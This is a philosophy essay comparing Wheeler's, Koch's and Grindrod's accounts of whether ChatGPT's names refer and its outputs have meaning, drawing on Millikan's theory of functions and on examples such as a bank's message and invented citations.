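Wheeler argues that the names ChatGPT produces can refer to particular people, even though its designers never thought about most of them. His example is a message from his bank. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which the bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name still refers to only one of them. Wheeler attributes this to an intention, shared by the bank and its customers, that names in such messages should pick out particular customers.

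Millikan's theory requires a small change to the argument. For ChatGPT's sentences to inherit a function, ChatGPT's own function must go beyond producing true sentences, since a product doesn't inherit the function of making it. The designers presumably wanted users to learn from the answers, so a sentence can inherit the function of informing the user. Its truth is then a normal condition for performing that function, just as matching the log is a normal condition for a chameleon's skin to hide the animal.

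### Did the developers intend truth?

Developers train a language model to do more than predict text. Koch describes a stage in which the model learns to give plausible answers to instructions. Without this stage, it might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Human feedback then makes its answers more helpful, harmless and honest.

Truth matters to some of these aims, but no model is intended only to produce true sentences. If a user asks for a bedtime story about a dragon, a list of true sentences would be a failure. The developers probably intend something closer to giving users what they ask for, within limits, which requires truth only when users want to know something.

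Wheeler could accept that, since an answer to a factual question would still be for informing the user. A harder problem for him is that words can have meaning without any aim at truth. Suppose a company sells a heater that tends to catch fire, and builds a chatbot to reassure its customers. The chatbot writes, "The heater is safe." The company never intended this sentence to be true, but it is false, and it misleads customers who believe it. If the sentence could be true or false only because a designer intended the chatbot to state truths, it would not be false.

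Aiming at truth is not enough for meaning either. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines a model that learns from an elaborate artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model could become good at predicting the symbols, but it would produce only well-formed strings, even if its developers sincerely wanted it to produce truths.

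Wheeler can exclude this case because he requires the designers to succeed. But then their success can't explain why the outputs are true or false, because the designers can succeed in producing true sentences only if the outputs already have truth-values.

Wheeler avoids this circle in another passage, where he defines success as producing a system that uses words as people use them in its training texts. This definition also covers the heater example, since the company's chatbot can mislead customers only if it uses "safe" as they do. But it gives the designers a smaller role, because the meaning comes from the way people already use words, and the designers build a system that follows this usage.

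### How could a general intention pick out one person?

The designers intend names to refer to the right people, but they don't have most of those people in mind. Their general intention can still determine whom a particular name should refer to if something else supplies the details, just as the log a chameleon sits on supplies the color its pigment mechanism should produce.

In Wheeler's bank example, he filled out a form, using "Samuel" to mean himself, and the bank's computer stored the name with his account. Without a record like this, the bank's intention would not determine which Samuel the message was for.

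For a language model, the obvious counterpart of the form is the text in which people used the name. Koch's account relies on such text. He starts from Kripke's view that a name spreads from speaker to speaker, beginning with the people who first gave it to someone. Later speakers refer to that person even if they know almost nothing about him. Koch imagines that Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If she then asks who Obama is, her question is about Obama, although everything she has heard about him is false.

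Kripke adds that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark does not continue the old chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but he argues that the intention is required only to keep the chain going, and that a model's design can do this too. Developers build models to go on using words as the training texts use them, and a model can't decide to do otherwise.

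Wheeler thinks this misdescribes training. On his account, training uses internet posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences that somebody meant. Someone could similarly count the "and"s in a philosophy book without caring about its arguments. In place of the chain, Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions, often very detailed ones.

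The comparison with counting "and"s is weak. "Einstein" often appears near "relativity" in the training texts because people used the name for the man who developed that theory. If they had called him something else, the model would produce that other name.

Koch's answer to another critic also helps him here. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objected to the claim that models use words exactly as the texts do, partly because models process words as lists of numbers. Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what people build models to do, and that a model need not do it the way humans do.

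Wheeler also concedes that the training texts must come from people who meant something by them, and that an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT would state no truths. The first point is puzzling if the texts contribute only word frequencies, since meaningless marks with the same frequencies would have produced the same model. Koch can explain it easily, because meaningless marks have no reference for a model to inherit.

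Design therefore matters in both accounts. Wheeler holds that design makes the outputs true or false, while descriptions pick out the people the outputs are about. In Koch's account, design preserves an existing connection between name and person. This fits better with the bank's message, in which a general intention worked only because a customer had already connected the name with himself.

But the chain does not easily account for new names. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's new text can inherit meaning from human text, but that new reference is harder to explain. Suppose a woman describes her new bakery and asks a chatbot to name it. It suggests "Third Crumb" and adds, "Third Crumb should open at seven." No training text used that name for her bakery. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name through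 a description. The developers' intention can also help explain the reference, because they meant the model to respond to users' requests, and her request identifies the bakery being named.

### ChatGPT's account of itself

Part of Wheeler's evidence against Koch comes from ChatGPT, which he reports is "quite explicit" that its developers did not build it the way Koch describes. The essay grew out of a long conversation with GPT-5, and an appendix prints some of the exchanges. In one, Wheeler asks why he should trust ChatGPT's account of how it works. According to the reply, the account comes from public documentation, not introspection, and is not authoritative about details such as internal activity.

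ChatGPT's answers are therefore second-hand evidence about training, though the broad facts in them are not in dispute. The documentation doesn't settle whether training of that kind preserves reference, which is a philosophical question.

The answers don't consistently support Wheeler either. According to one reply in the appendix to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a model's words "inherit their referential networks from human sources". According to another, the chain of communication survives in a model's statistical dependence on how people have used a name. Both are closer to Koch's view. Wheeler may have influenced the first reply by suggesting in the question that meaning might require a connection with people who intend something.

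### Fabricated answers

Chatbots sometimes invent people and publications, or make up facts about real people. On Millikan's theory, a false answer can still be for informing the user, just as Christopher Robin's brake is still for stopping the train. This matters because an answer must mean something to be false, and a made-up answer would mean nothing if an output's meaning depended on its performing its function. Wheeler's argument also allows false answers to have meaning, because he requires the designers to succeed with the system as a whole, not with every sentence.

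Fabrications also help to decide whether a name refers through a description or through a chain of earlier uses. Suppose a chatbot falsely writes that a real lawyer, Maria Dunn, went to prison for theft, and also gets her age, city and employer wrong. She would rightly complain that it had produced falsehoods about her. But if the name referred to whoever best fitted the description, it might refer to somebody else, or to nobody. On Koch's account, the name refers to her if it comes from texts that used it for her, however many details are wrong.

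Suppose the chatbot invents a biologist called Harlan Veitch and credits him with a 1987 article on how bees navigate. By coincidence, there is a dentist called Harlan Veitch, though he doesn't appear in the training texts, and a biologist with a different name published such an article that year.

The chatbot's "Harlan Veitch" seems to refer to neither the dentist nor the biologist. Koch's example of a made-up name, "Buguhajorishka", is similar to the dentist's case, since someone who utters it at random does not refer to a stranger who happens to have that name. A theory based on descriptions has more trouble with the real biologist, who fits everything except the name. The developers' intention can't supply a referent, since nothing connects this use of the name with a particular person. But it does explain why the answer fails, because the answer was supposed to tell the user about a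 real article.

### Meaning from an existing language

Grindrod uses Millikan's theory without relying on the developers' intentions. Some theories explain how mental states come to be about things, and others explain how words do. Grindrod argues that a model's outputs call for the second kind, so those outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states.

In Millikan's theory of language, words and grammatical forms survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. People keep making statements partly because hearers often believe them, and hearers keep believing statements partly because enough of them are true. Each use of a word gets its function from the lineage of earlier uses it belongs to, whatever the speaker has in mind.

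According to Grindrod, a model's outputs are meaningful if they belong to the same lineages as human uses of those words. The training texts record people using words for various purposes, and training makes a model sensitive to where each word served those purposes. An ant whose trail happens to spell a sentence has not used any words, because earlier uses of those words do not explain the trail.

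Under Millikan's 1989 definition, words have a direct function in Grindrod's account and a derived one in Wheeler's. The heater chatbot's "safe" copies earlier uses of the word, and if English speakers had used a different word, the chatbot would have produced that one. "Safe" therefore has its usual meaning even though the company had no interest in the truth. The strings from the artificial language have no such meaning, because their symbols never had a function in communication.

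Grindrod does not extend this to a very simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it, because the functions of words don't help explain that program's choices. But if the program often puts "water" after "hot", that is partly because people have had reasons to talk about hot water, so the line is hard to draw. It may be better to say that the program's words have their usual meanings but that most of its strings don't form sentences. A photocopied "No smoking" sign still means that people must not smoke, even though the photocopier understands nothing.

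Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject all these accounts in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that outputs have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. The photocopied sign and the bank's message suggest that the machine itself need not have the intention. But somebody wrote the original sign, and people set up the bank's system, so one could still insist on an intention somewhere behind the words. Wheeler's appeal to the designers would then matter again.

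A word's lineage also may not settle what the word means on a particular occasion, and Grindrod accepts that ambiguity and context need more work. "Bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money, and "that" can refer to almost anything. When people speak, their intentions are one plausible way to determine which meaning applies.

A model's intended function might help determine what its words mean. If a user asks why the bank of a stream is collapsing, the developers meant the model to answer that question, so "bank" in its answer is supposed to mean the edge of the stream. English supplies the possible meanings, and the intended function and the user's question together select one.

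### Words and internal states

A thermostat also shows that the meaning of an output need not determine the function of the parts inside. The words on the display mean what they do because they belong to English, while the metal strip inside gets its function from whoever put it there. Nobody assigned particular functions to the learned units in a language model, and these units have no history of use between speakers and hearers, so Grindrod's account of words doesn't apply to them.

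Grindrod doubts that language models have internal states that are about the world. Replying to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Grindrod argues that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal part of training, gave them such states. On Millikan's theory, however, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, since a few strokes of a file can give a spoon's edge a new function. But Grindrod's account of words would still hold even if a model's internal states represented only patterns in text, as *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues is the case for models trained only to predict text.

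An inherited function can settle more about an output than about an internal state. If the developers meant a model to inform its users, a fluent but false answer to a factual question is a failure. Suppose a unit inside the model becomes active before the model writes about rain. The developers' intention may give this unit the function of helping the model answer correctly, but it doesn't determine whether the unit represents the rain or only what newspapers report about it. If the model writes "It rained in Leeds on Monday", the sentence is about the weather in Leeds either way.
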